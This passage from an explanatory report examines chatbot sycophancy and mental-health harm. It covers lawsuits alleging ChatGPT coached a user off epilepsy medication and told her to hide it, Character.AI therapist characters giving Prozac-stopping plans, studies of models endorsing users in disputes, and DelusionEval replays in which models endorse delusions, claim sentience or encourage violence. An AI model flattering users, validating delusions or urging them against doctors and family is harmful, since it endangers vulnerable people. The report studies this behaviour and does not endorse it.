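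If the account is accurate, the chatbot's praise for Wan's refusal of the blood test was sycophantic validation. Its reassurances are harder to classify, because Wan said she was worried, and a chatbot that simply agreed would have told her to see a doctor. But people often voice a worry hoping to hear that all is well, and Li and colleagues' test for sycophancy counts a hope for reassurance as a cue. The advice to hide the reduction went beyond agreement, as did ChatGPT's alleged advice to Adam Raine not to confide in his mother.

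The medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which kills about one in 1,000 adults with the condition each year. A test after her death found that her lamotrigine level was about a fifth of the minimum doctors consider effective. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told The New York Times that he would not have considered taking her off the drug.

For an average patient, the chance of such a death in any given month is about one in 12,000, so coincidence is unlikely. It is still possible, because more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and families sue only when something terrible has happened. Even if stopping the drug killed her, her parents must still show that she would have kept taking it without ChatGPT, and she already wanted a lower dose. Their best evidence may be the 158 expressions of concern, since each gave ChatGPT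 an opportunity to send her back to her doctor. No court has ruled on the claim.

OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking". It said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT, that newer models were better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). GPT-4o was an older model by then, but OpenAI still offered it in ChatGPT until 13 February, the day after Wan died.

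#### The argument from OpenAI's own rules

The family's lawyers rely partly on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Under these rules, no user can override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," the lawyers write. They also argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

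The Raines had already compared suicide methods with copyrighted books. The Wans' comparison is stronger because it uses OpenAI's own ranking of its rules. That ranking matters a great deal if a model tends to agree with users, because a rule they can override protects them only if the model resists their pressure.

A complete ban on advice about prescription drugs, however, would stop people from getting advice about a missed dose at midnight, or about whether a cold remedy is safe with their tablets. A narrower rule could forbid a chatbot to write a schedule for stopping a prescribed drug without a doctor's involvement, or to help a patient hide such a schedule. That would have covered most of what the parents allege, and few other users would have missed the help. Publishing such a rule would not guarantee that the model followed it.

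Other cases besides Wan's involve medical or drug advice. A man who survived a blood clot in his lungs sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician, then dropped that advice, played down his symptoms and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to get help, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. Another family blames ChatGPT's advice for their son Sam Nelson's accidental overdose, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. OpenAI again replied that he had used an earlier version that was no longer available.

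### Five therapist characters and a user on Prozac

In both Wan's case and the blood-clot case, ChatGPT allegedly gave cautious advice before it gave dangerous advice. Two American consumer groups, the Consumer Federation of America and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, saw the same sequence in a test on Character.AI. For *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), one researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who took the antidepressant Prozac and was unhappy with the drug and their psychiatrist. The researcher had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular characters, four therapists and a psychiatrist.

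Two of the five chatbots eventually gave the user a plan for coming off Prozac. One was a therapist character. The user first mentioned stopping in the 48th message, and the character asked about side effects and whether the user's doctor knew. About 15 messages later, it was praising the user's bravery. When the user asked directly whether stopping was a good idea, it became cautious again and warned about withdrawal symptoms. About 30 messages later, it supplied the plan. When the user mentioned that the psychiatrist thought Prozac was helping, the character replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

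The psychiatrist character resisted for longer. When the user wanted to go back to life before medication, it asked whether they had truly been better then "or just quieter in your pain", a question a good psychiatrist might also ask. But about 90 messages after the subject first came up, the user thanked the character and said they had not previously felt strong enough to come off Prozac. It answered, "I'm proud of you", and offered to talk through a gradual reduction. It later said that the risks were worth it.

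The other three characters also flattered the user and sided with them against the drug or the psychiatrist, though they did not go as far. One said the user knew their own mind "better than anyone with a clipboard ever could".

The test was small, and Hengesbach and Winters do not present it as a comprehensive review. It had one conversation per character, and the five characters were not a random sample. Even if they had been, a result of two out of five would give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85%. The researcher also steered the conversations. By thanking the psychiatrist character for the strength to stop, the researcher treated the decision as already made, and a different patient might have dropped the subject after the first warning. Both groups campaign for regulation of chatbots, though the report quotes enough of the exchanges for readers to judge the replies themselves.

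The length of the conversations may explain the change. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. This explanation also fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's earlier messages had a lasting influence on its later ones. But the user in the consumer groups' test became more determined as the conversation went on, so the test cannot separate the effect of length from that of persistence. A researcher could separate them by making the same request after 100 messages about an unrelated topic, such as gardening.

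### Advice about personal conflicts

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have everyday questions, such as whether they owe their sister an apology, rather than whether to stop taking a drug. Cheng and colleagues published the final version of their study of such everyday advice in *Science* in March 2026, with one more experiment than the 2025 preprint.

The researchers first compared 11 models with people on three sets of prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge whether most of the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, close to the 50% reported in the preprint. The researchers tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the April 2025 update that made the model more agreeable did not cause this result.

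| Prompts | Number | How often people endorsed the user | Result for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% higher |
| Reddit disputes in which voters had blamed the user | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about possibly harmful acts, such as faking a signature | 6,560 | No figure | 47% |

The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points, which would mean that models endorsed about 87% of users who asked for general advice, compared with 39% for people. The study's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and no rate can be 49% higher, in relative terms, than the Reddit voters' 0%. If the figure were a relative increase, the models' rate on general advice would be about 58%.

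Cheng and colleagues also calculated these rates only from replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, because the labels for vaguer replies were unreliable. For a typical model, that left 1,432 of the 6,560 replies to harmful statements. A rate of 47% among those means that roughly one in ten of all the replies explicitly endorsed the act. Some of the excluded replies may have endorsed it implicitly, for example by helping without comment.

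The Reddit result has a different weakness. The researchers told the models to answer only whether the user was at fault, so random answers would also have cleared about half of the users. Showing that the models favoured users, rather than judged badly, would also require testing them on disputes in which voters had sided with the user. Still, users whom voters had found at fault had about an even chance of being told they were not.

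#### What one agreeable reply did

The three experiments had 2,405 participants, all in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from Reddit and read a reply that said they were either right or wrong. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own in an eight-round chat with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the participant's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified.

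Afterwards, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how the ratings differed between people who got the agreeable replies and those who got the critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Certainty of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
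| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's supposed source | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which was the most realistic experiment. If one picked a person at random from each group in the live chat, the one who had talked to the agreeable chatbot would be surer of being right about 67% of the time and less willing to make amends about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. These percentages rely on an estimate of the spread of the ratings, calculated from the published confidence intervals.

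Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined dispute, which is closer to behaviour than a rating. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

Agreeable replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may explain part of the effect, though the researchers did not test it directly.

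#### What the experiments leave open

All of these figures compare agreement with criticism, with no neutral group, so some of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. The design supports the claim that a chatbot's comments on a quarrel change people's minds, but it can't show how much of the change came from sycophancy.

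In the live chat, nobody checked who had been at fault. Some participants may have done nothing wrong, in which case the critical chatbot would have been the harmful one, because it pushed them to apologise without reason. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because Reddit's voters had already judged the person to be at fault, but participants had no real relationship at stake. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, so the effect could have faded by the next day.

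*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science*, accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but says that methodological and interpretive questions remain. The three experiments found effects in the same direction, but one team ran them all, so they are not independent replications.

#### Why users would not complain

People in the live chat rated the replies of the chatbot that agreed with them higher than those of the critical chatbot. They also trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Participants called the two chatbots fair, honest or objective about equally often. The thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added in April 2025 would have rewarded agreeable replies.

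Common safeguards made little difference. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its replies influenced them just as much. This suggests that notices like the one below Character.AI's chats, which tells users to treat everything as fiction, may do little to limit a reply's influence. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no difference to people's judgements either, so making a chatbot sound less friendly might not make its advice safer.

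These participants were not in crisis, and their willingness to make amends fell by only half a point on a seven-point scale. But surveys cited by Cheng and colleagues found that nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice, so even a small effect could add up. To use invented numbers, if ten million people a week asked a chatbot about a quarrel and an agreeable reply stopped one in 100 of them from apologising, there would be 100,000 fewer apologies a week. Some of those people would apologise later, and others would have been right not to.

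This kind of harm would be very hard to trace, because someone whose friend never apologises has no reason to suspect a chatbot. The friend may remember the conversation with the chatbot as good advice.

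## How many people are harmed

Nobody knows how many psychotic episodes and suicides chatbots have helped to cause, although doctors and coroners record the episodes and deaths themselves. Other harms, such as a friend never getting an apology because a chatbot told the user they were right, will not appear in any statistics. Published figures range from 17 cases to more than a million people a week, mainly because they count different things.

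### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The largest figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. The company used software to look for signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that Sam Altman had claimed 800 million weekly users earlier that month, and the last column below applies OpenAI's percentages to that number.

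| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The figures in the last column add up to about three million, but the number of people is lower because some users show more than one sign. The suicide percentage for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the percentage for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

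These are OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress, regardless of how ChatGPT responded. A man who mentions a suicide plan and gets a helpline number counts the same as one whose plan ChatGPT endorses. OpenAI also didn't measure how many people turn to ChatGPT for mental health help, although Windows Central described the 560,000 that way. For example, someone in a manic episode may only want help with a business plan.

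Rare conditions are also hard to count accurately. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose that 50 of every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the software detects 40 of them and wrongly flags 30 of the other 99,950. It would report 70 cases, or 0.07% of users, instead of 50. The false-alarm rate would be only 0.03%, but 43% of the flags would be wrong. OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its software, and the company warns that its estimates may change materially.

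The weekly figure alone also doesn't give a yearly total, because the same people may be counted in more than one week. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would still be 1.2 million. If they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million.

Estimating how many of these distressed users are harmed would require knowing how often ChatGPT answers them badly. OpenAI says an update reduced undesired replies by 65% to 80%, but it does not give the rate before the update. If one in ten of the 1.2 million users had received a bad reply each week, a 65% reduction would leave 42,000 people a week receiving one. If it had been one in 1,000, the reduction would leave 420. OpenAI's test scores don't supply the missing rate, because the company chose test conversations that were likely to provoke bad replies. Experts also disagree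 about which replies are bad. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time.

### Danish psychiatric records

Clinicians' notes should contain fewer false alarms than software produces, because someone has examined the patient. Østergaard, the psychiatrist who warned in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions, and two colleagues searched the notes of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked through more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested.

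The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for the illness of 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five).

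The 38 patients make up 0.07% of the psychiatric patients covered over almost three years. OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania is also 0.07%, but this is a coincidence, because that figure is a share of ChatGPT users in a week.

The Danish figure probably undercounts patients with chatbot-related problems. Nobody asked the patients systematically about chatbots, so a case appears only if the patient mentioned one and the clinician wrote it down. If only 5% of the patients used a chatbot during those years, that would be about 2,700 people, but the notes mention chatbots for 126. ChatGPT was also the only product name in the search, so a note about "Gemini" or "Replika" would not appear unless it contained the word "chatbot". Østergaard called the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Healthcare in Europe, and said he feared the problem was more common than most people think.

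However, 38 could be too high a count of patients harmed by chatbots. The researchers included patients whose delusions were about a chatbot, even if it had written nothing to encourage those delusions. They also included patients who had used a chatbot to count calories or ask about methods of suicide. Those uses can be dangerous, but supplying a calorie count is not validation. The 11 patients with delusions are the most likely to have received sycophantic validation, but the published account omits the details of their cases to protect their privacy.

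Mentions of chatbots in the notes became more frequent over time. More patients were using chatbots by 2025, and clinicians may also have become more likely to ask about them. The study cannot separate these explanations from a real increase in harm.

### Cases that people report themselves

The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected almost 450 stories, according to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*. The group also helped Moore and colleagues find participants for their study of 19 chat logs. Etienne Brisson founded it after his previously stable uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and began to cut off relatives. Brisson decided that collecting evidence of harm was the best way to bring about regulation, so the group looks for harm and has no reason to look for users who were not harmed.

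Jim, whose story the Pulitzer Center published, was one of the people who found the group. He had once been addicted to heroin and had diagnoses of ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder, but he had never experienced psychosis or mania before he began talking to Grok. (Grok is better known for abusive posts, so the same product can cause both kinds of harm.) He might never have contacted Brisson's group if he hadn't bought a new phone months after his crisis and happened to see an article about the group in its built-in news feed.

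The group's 450 stories would represent 4,500 people if one affected person in ten finds the group, or 450,000 if one in 1,000 does, which is close to OpenAI's weekly figure for psychosis and mania. Nobody knows the proportion, and it changes whenever a newspaper writes about the group, so growth in the number of stories may only reflect growing publicity.

Counts based on news reports also depend on editors' choices. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that Hamilton Morrin and colleagues found 17 detailed cases in articles from April to June 2025. These are enough to identify common themes, such as a spiritual awakening or a messianic mission, but they can't be used to estimate how often such cases occur, because journalists choose striking cases and rarely write about a user who briefly believed something odd and then stopped.

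Academic research has not established how many people are harmed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* began with 3,137 articles and kept 119, which it divided into five categories, including conceptual papers, tests of chatbots on invented cases, and studies that link dependence on chatbots to psychiatric symptoms. None of the categories is for studies that count new cases in a population. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes the chatbot as one of several factors in the patient's illness, and not the main one. It concludes that researchers still need to follow whole populations over time to find out how often such harm occurs.

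### Deaths and the base rate

News reports and lawsuits have linked at least 16 suicides since 2023 to chatbots. The total depends heavily on which cases are included. According to Indian police, two young women who died in March 2026 had searched ChatGPT for information about suicide, which does not suggest that it encouraged them. A list of suicides also leaves out a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who died after a fall in March 2025 while hurrying to catch a train to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman. It leaves out Bowen Wan too, whose parents blame ChatGPT for advising her to come off her epilepsy medication.

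Lawsuits are an even less reliable guide to the number of deaths. OpenAI faces dozens of private suits, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), but some come from survivors and others concern violence. A death also leads to a suit only if the family finds the conversations, suspects the chatbot and can get a lawyer.

The more basic problem is the base rate. Suppose that nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year and that ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. Among 800 million users, one would still expect

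800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 suicides a year,

or almost 200 a day. The true number may be quite different, because ChatGPT users differ from the general population in age, country and health. A rate of five in 100,000 would give 40,000 deaths, and 15 would give 120,000.

Some of these people would have told ChatGPT that they wanted to die, because people confide in tools they use every day. If one in 20 did so in the weeks before death, 3,600 deaths a year would follow such a conversation, even if ChatGPT caused none of them. That is more than 200 times the number of suicides that reports and lawsuits have linked to all chatbots over more than three years. So a suicide that follows a conversation with a chatbot is, by itself, weak evidence that the conversation contributed to it.

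The same calculation also shows why a small number of known cases should not reassure anyone. If ChatGPT increased the suicide rate among its users by only 0.1%, about 72 more people would die each year, and most of their families might never read the chats. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* reported that Altman has defended ChatGPT by arguing that almost a billion people use it. With that many users, some tragedies will coincide with ChatGPT use by chance, but even a tiny increase in risk would also cause additional deaths.

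Nobody could detect an increase of 72 deaths by counting, because the yearly total would vary by more than that by chance even if the underlying risk stayed the same. For a count of 72,000 rare and independent events, the typical variation is the square root of 72,000, or about 268, and in 95% of years the total would fall within about 530 of the average. An increase of 72 is only 0.1%, and it would have to reach roughly 0.7% to stand out, even with a perfect record of every user's death and exact knowledge of how many to expect.

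If 25 in 100,000 people had a first psychotic episode each year, about 200,000 ChatGPT users would have one even if chatbots were harmless. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood, and young adults also use chatbots the most. Shaw Local's *Patients turning to AI chatbots for medical advice risking dangerous missteps* (2026) reports a survey by KFF, an American health research organisation, in which adults under 30 were about three times as likely as those over 50 to use AI for mental health information. A simple comparison of users with non-users would therefore find more new psychosis among users, even if chatbots caused none of it.

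Transcripts provide better evidence of harm than counts do. ChatGPT allegedly urged Adam Raine not to leave evidence of his plan where his family might find it. The base rate of suicidality among users can explain why a suicidal boy was talking to ChatGPT, but not why it gave that reply. A court can weigh the reply in his case, but a national estimate would require knowing how many other people received similar replies and what happened to them.

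### People whom chatbots help

Chatbots may also prevent harm. Surveys suggest that roughly 25% to 50% of people use general chatbots for their mental health, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*. Some of these estimates come from the general population in Germany and Britain, and others from Americans who already use chatbots, so the upper figure probably does not apply to everyone. People would be unlikely to use chatbots this way if they got nothing from it, but participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise.

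The Danish researchers also looked for benefits in the same notes. They found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to learn about their illness, talk through problems or feel less lonely. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks. The similar counts for benefit and harm, 32 and 38, don't make the two equal, because one patient feeling less lonely does not make up for another becoming suicidal. Clinicians may also be more likely to write about a chatbot when it causes trouble, so benefits may be more common than the notes suggest.

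The evidence is stronger for chatbots designed for mental health care. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* reports that evaluations of two of them, Woebot and Wysa, suggest benefits for depression and anxiety. It describes the research as preliminary, with many studies mainly testing whether people will use the product. The results also don't transfer easily to ChatGPT, which has to answer almost anything, while a company that builds a chatbot for therapy exercises can restrict what it discusses. Trial participants usually know that they need help, and researchers often exclude people at immediate risk of suicide, the group most relevant here.

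Randomised trials of chatbots can show whether symptoms improve over several weeks, but a trial of a few hundred people would almost certainly miss a rare serious harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial that gave it to 100 people would have a 99% chance of recording no such harm.

Some users believe that a chatbot stopped them from killing themselves. Their testimony, like that of bereaved families, cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Most people who consider suicide do not die by it, so these users might have survived anyway. Unlike the dead, they can at least describe what the conversation meant to them. But deaths that did not happen don't lead to lawsuits, so public attention will tend to focus on cases of harm.

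Benefits and harms can also offset each other in national figures. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides and prevented 272, there would be 72 fewer suicides overall. The company could truthfully claim to have saved lives on balance, but 200 families would still have a grievance. The two totals matter more to designers than the difference, because a better design might prevent the 200 deaths and still save the other 272 people.

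### Comparing the two failures

Meta's figure for BlenderBot 3 and OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT are similar in size but measure different things. In 2022, users flagged 0.11% of BlenderBot 3's messages as inappropriate. In 2025, OpenAI's software found signs of suicidal planning in 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which measures how many users were vulnerable, not how often ChatGPT responded badly.

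Some rates are also per message and others per user. If every reply had a 0.11% chance of being inappropriate, someone who received five replies would have a 0.55% chance of seeing at least one such reply, and someone who received 20 would have a 2.2% chance. The rate per message therefore looks much smaller, even when both rates describe the same conversations.

ChatGPT's audience is also far larger than BlenderBot 3's was, so total harm from either abusive output or sycophantic validation could have grown since 2022 even if the risk to each user fell. No 2022 rate is available for sycophantic validation.

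Even with comparable rates for both harms, one would have to decide how many insults are as bad as one death. Most people would accept a great many insults to prevent a suicide, but an insult might also contribute to a suicide, as the Michigan student's sister worried. A fair comparison would require tracking what happened to people after each kind of reply, and no study has done so.

### Studies that could measure attributable harm

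The cleanest way to measure an effect is to assign people at random to different conditions and compare the results. For instance, researchers could compare a company's current chatbot with one that questions implausible claims. The difficulty is the number of people needed. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of an outcome in the two groups, a common approximation for the size of each group is

7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

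The constant 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. The table uses the assumed suicide rate of nine in 100,000 and OpenAI's weekly rate for signs of suicidal planning.

| Outcome | Size of the effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide within a year | Risk doubles | 260,000 |
| Suicide within a year | Risk rises by 10% | 18 million |
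| Suicide within a year | Risk rises by 0.1% | 174 billion |
| Signs of suicidal planning within a week | Risk rises by 10% | 1.1 million |

A trial would need far more people than are alive to detect the 0.1% increase. But a trial with 1.1 million users in each group is feasible for a company with 800 million users. OpenAI could also have used the A/B test it ran before the April 2025 update to record whether users of the new model were more likely to show signs of crisis later.

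Recorded signs of crisis are a flawed measure because a warm chatbot may encourage people to confide suicidal thoughts that they would have kept from a colder one. The recorded signs could then rise while actual distress stayed the same or fell. To check, a company could send users of both chatbots the same questionnaire, or ask for their consent to compare hospital records.

Researchers could also study changes that companies have already made. The April 2025 update made ChatGPT more agreeable for about four days, and researchers could check whether emergency visits rose during those days in places where many people used it. Four days is too short to detect an effect on suicides. At the assumed rate, one would expect about 490 deaths among 500 million weekly users in that time, and chance alone could change that number by more than 40 either way. Character.AI's November 2025 ban on open-ended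 chat for minors lasted longer and had a clear age cutoff, so researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who kept it, though some teenagers will have lied about their age.

For psychosis, a case-control study would be cheaper. Researchers would ask patients with a first episode about their chatbot use before they became ill, then ask similar people without psychosis the same questions. Suppose 30 of 100 patients had been heavy users, compared with 15 of 100 in the other group. The patients' odds of heavy use (30 to 70) would be about 2.4 times the other group's (15 to 85). If heavy use had caused the whole difference, it would account for about 18 of the 100 cases.

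Heavy chatbot use probably would not have caused the whole difference. In the months before a first episode, people often sleep badly and withdraw from friends, and either could lead them to spend long nights with a chatbot. Dated chat logs would show whether heavy use began before or after the first strange messages. Denmark would be a good place to study this if clinicians there began to ask every patient about chatbots, because its health records already cover whole regions.

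None of these designs would isolate the effect of sycophancy, because heavy users are also exposed to everything else a chatbot does. To isolate it, researchers would need to compare the conversations of people who died or became psychotic with those of people who sent similar messages and recovered, and check whether the chatbot endorsed harmful beliefs more often in the first group. Only the companies hold enough conversations to find the second group, and they would have to let independent researchers read them under strict privacy rules. Researchers could also search the same conversations for insults and threats, and so measure the rates of both failures in the same unit.

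## Whether newer models validate less

Researchers cannot yet count the people whom chatbots harm, but they can compare how an older and a newer model reply to the same conversation. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this in *DelusionEval*, using real conversations from 18 of the 19 users whose chat logs the same group had studied in March.

### Replaying the logs

The researchers cut the logs into overlapping passages of up to 20 messages. They looked for 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. For each behaviour, they kept up to 50 passages in which the original chatbot clearly showed it, leaving 589 different passages.

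They then gave 16 models each passage up to a certain user message and had each model write the next reply. For the following message they went back to the original transcript, so if a model had just disputed a user's belief, the transcript would show it as having agreed. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged whether each reply showed the behaviour.

Mehta and colleagues had recommended testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, and this method tests that one reply at a time. It cannot show how the user would have reacted to the correction, or whether the user would have persuaded the model to abandon it.

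The researchers group four of the behaviours as delusional: endorsing a delusion, claiming or implying sentience, claiming abilities the chatbot lacks, and talking about metaphysical themes. Among OpenAI's models, the share of replies showing these behaviours rose from 32.3% in GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, to 50.3% in GPT-4o. It was about 49% in GPT-4.1 and fell to 15.6% in GPT-5.4, from March 2026.

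Even the 15.6% probably overstates how much GPT-5.4 validates, because most of it comes from metaphysical talk, which can be harmless in a story or a conversation about religion. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of replies, compared with 36.7% for GPT-4o. The table shows four of the 16 behaviours. Each percentage covers only the passages chosen for that behaviour, so it is not a rate for ordinary conversations.

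| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the logs | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 18.5% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o, rerun (OpenAI) | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
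| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

Judging a model by a single measure can be misleading. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score on their test is not evidence that a model is clinically safe.

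#### The effect of choosing bad conversations

In the first three columns, every model looks better than the original chatbots. This includes GPT-4o, which wrote about 64% of the chatbot messages in the passages. In the logs, 86.2% of replies were delusional, compared with 50.3% when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same passages.

Most of that gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the passages. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion half the time, more or less at random. If someone keeps only the conversations in which it did so and reruns the same chatbot on them, it will endorse the delusion about half the time. The chatbot will seem to have improved by 50 percentage points without having changed. The rerun also lacked the memory and system prompt that the original users had in ChatGPT, and it used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which may have contributed to the gap.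 Because of these differences, the researchers think their test may understate how often some real chatbots behave this way.

The fair comparison is therefore between GPT-5.4 and the GPT-4o rerun. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies is 70.6 percentage points lower than the rate in the logs, but about half of that drop appears when GPT-4o answers again. The remaining 34.7 points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6) are the difference between the two models.

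Even this comparison may be slightly unfair to GPT-4o. The rerun corrects for chance, but the passages still come largely from conversations in which GPT-4o tended to go wrong, and other models may go wrong in different ones. Comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-4 Turbo largely avoids this problem, because neither is known to have written the passages. GPT-5.4's rate was still only about half of GPT-4 Turbo's.

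#### Differences between companies

Progress at other companies is less clear. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro (32.1% against 59.8%), but the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed them more often than the previous version (61.9% against 47.7%). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment to users about twice as often as the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5.

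Grok 4.20 did worst, encouraging violence in 14.9% of replies. That was slightly more than the original chatbots (14.6%), even though the choice of passages should have favored Grok.

Letting a model reason before it answered made little difference. In one example, a user of a Qwen model wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's inception and urging them to honour their AI's autonomy. The model's reasoning ruled out claiming to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but treated the model as alive "within the narrative", and it answered as a loving being born for this mission. OpenAI had also described Allan Brooks's three-week conversation as role play. A model can follow a rule against false claims and still mislead someone who does not think the conversation is fiction.

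GPT-5.1's role as judge is a possible weakness. On an earlier set of messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 79.8% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.51. GPT-5.1 is an OpenAI model, as are the models that endorsed the fewest delusions. OpenAI and Google both helped fund the research.

However, human raters reached a similar ranking when they scored replies from five models in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, by Luke Nicholls and colleagues. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were high-risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were much safer.

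### Longer conversations

The two studies disagree about what happens as a conversation grows. Moore and colleagues added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each passage and tested GPT-5.4 again. With no extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies. With 350 extra messages, it failed in 41.1%. (GPT-4o's 30.0% in the table is the share of replies that did discourage self-harm, so the match is a coincidence.)

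Each extra 100 messages also raised the share of delusional replies by about four percentage points and the share expressing attachment by about six. These estimates allow for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, so GPT-5.4 copying the replies presented as its own does not fully explain the increases.

The self-harm result rests on 40 passages from six people. The score covers every reply in a passage, so some failures may be replies to a message about something else. Still, GPT-5.4 did well in the main test, which makes the decline more worrying. The longest conversation in the logs was more than ten times as long as anything in this test.

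For a study by Nicholls and colleagues, a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and talked to GPT-5 for 116 turns in September 2025. By the end the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The researchers tested the five models with none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, sending the same 16 messages each time. With more history, the risky models tended to get worse, while the safer two intervened more and often admitted the chatbot's earlier mistakes so that a change of tone would not feel like a betrayal.

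The content of the extra messages may explain the difference. Lee's conversation was written to be alarming, so a model that reads all of it has more evidence that he is ill. The earlier part of a real log may be mostly ordinary chat or affection, which sets a tone for the model to continue but contains few warning signs. Nicholls and colleagues also used only one fictional user. For now, the safest conclusion is that single-message tests can either overstate or understate how much a model validates users.

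### Tests with invented users

Other tests replace the real user with a script or another chatbot. Researchers can then test many models cheaply and without using anyone's private messages, but the results depend on the character they invent.

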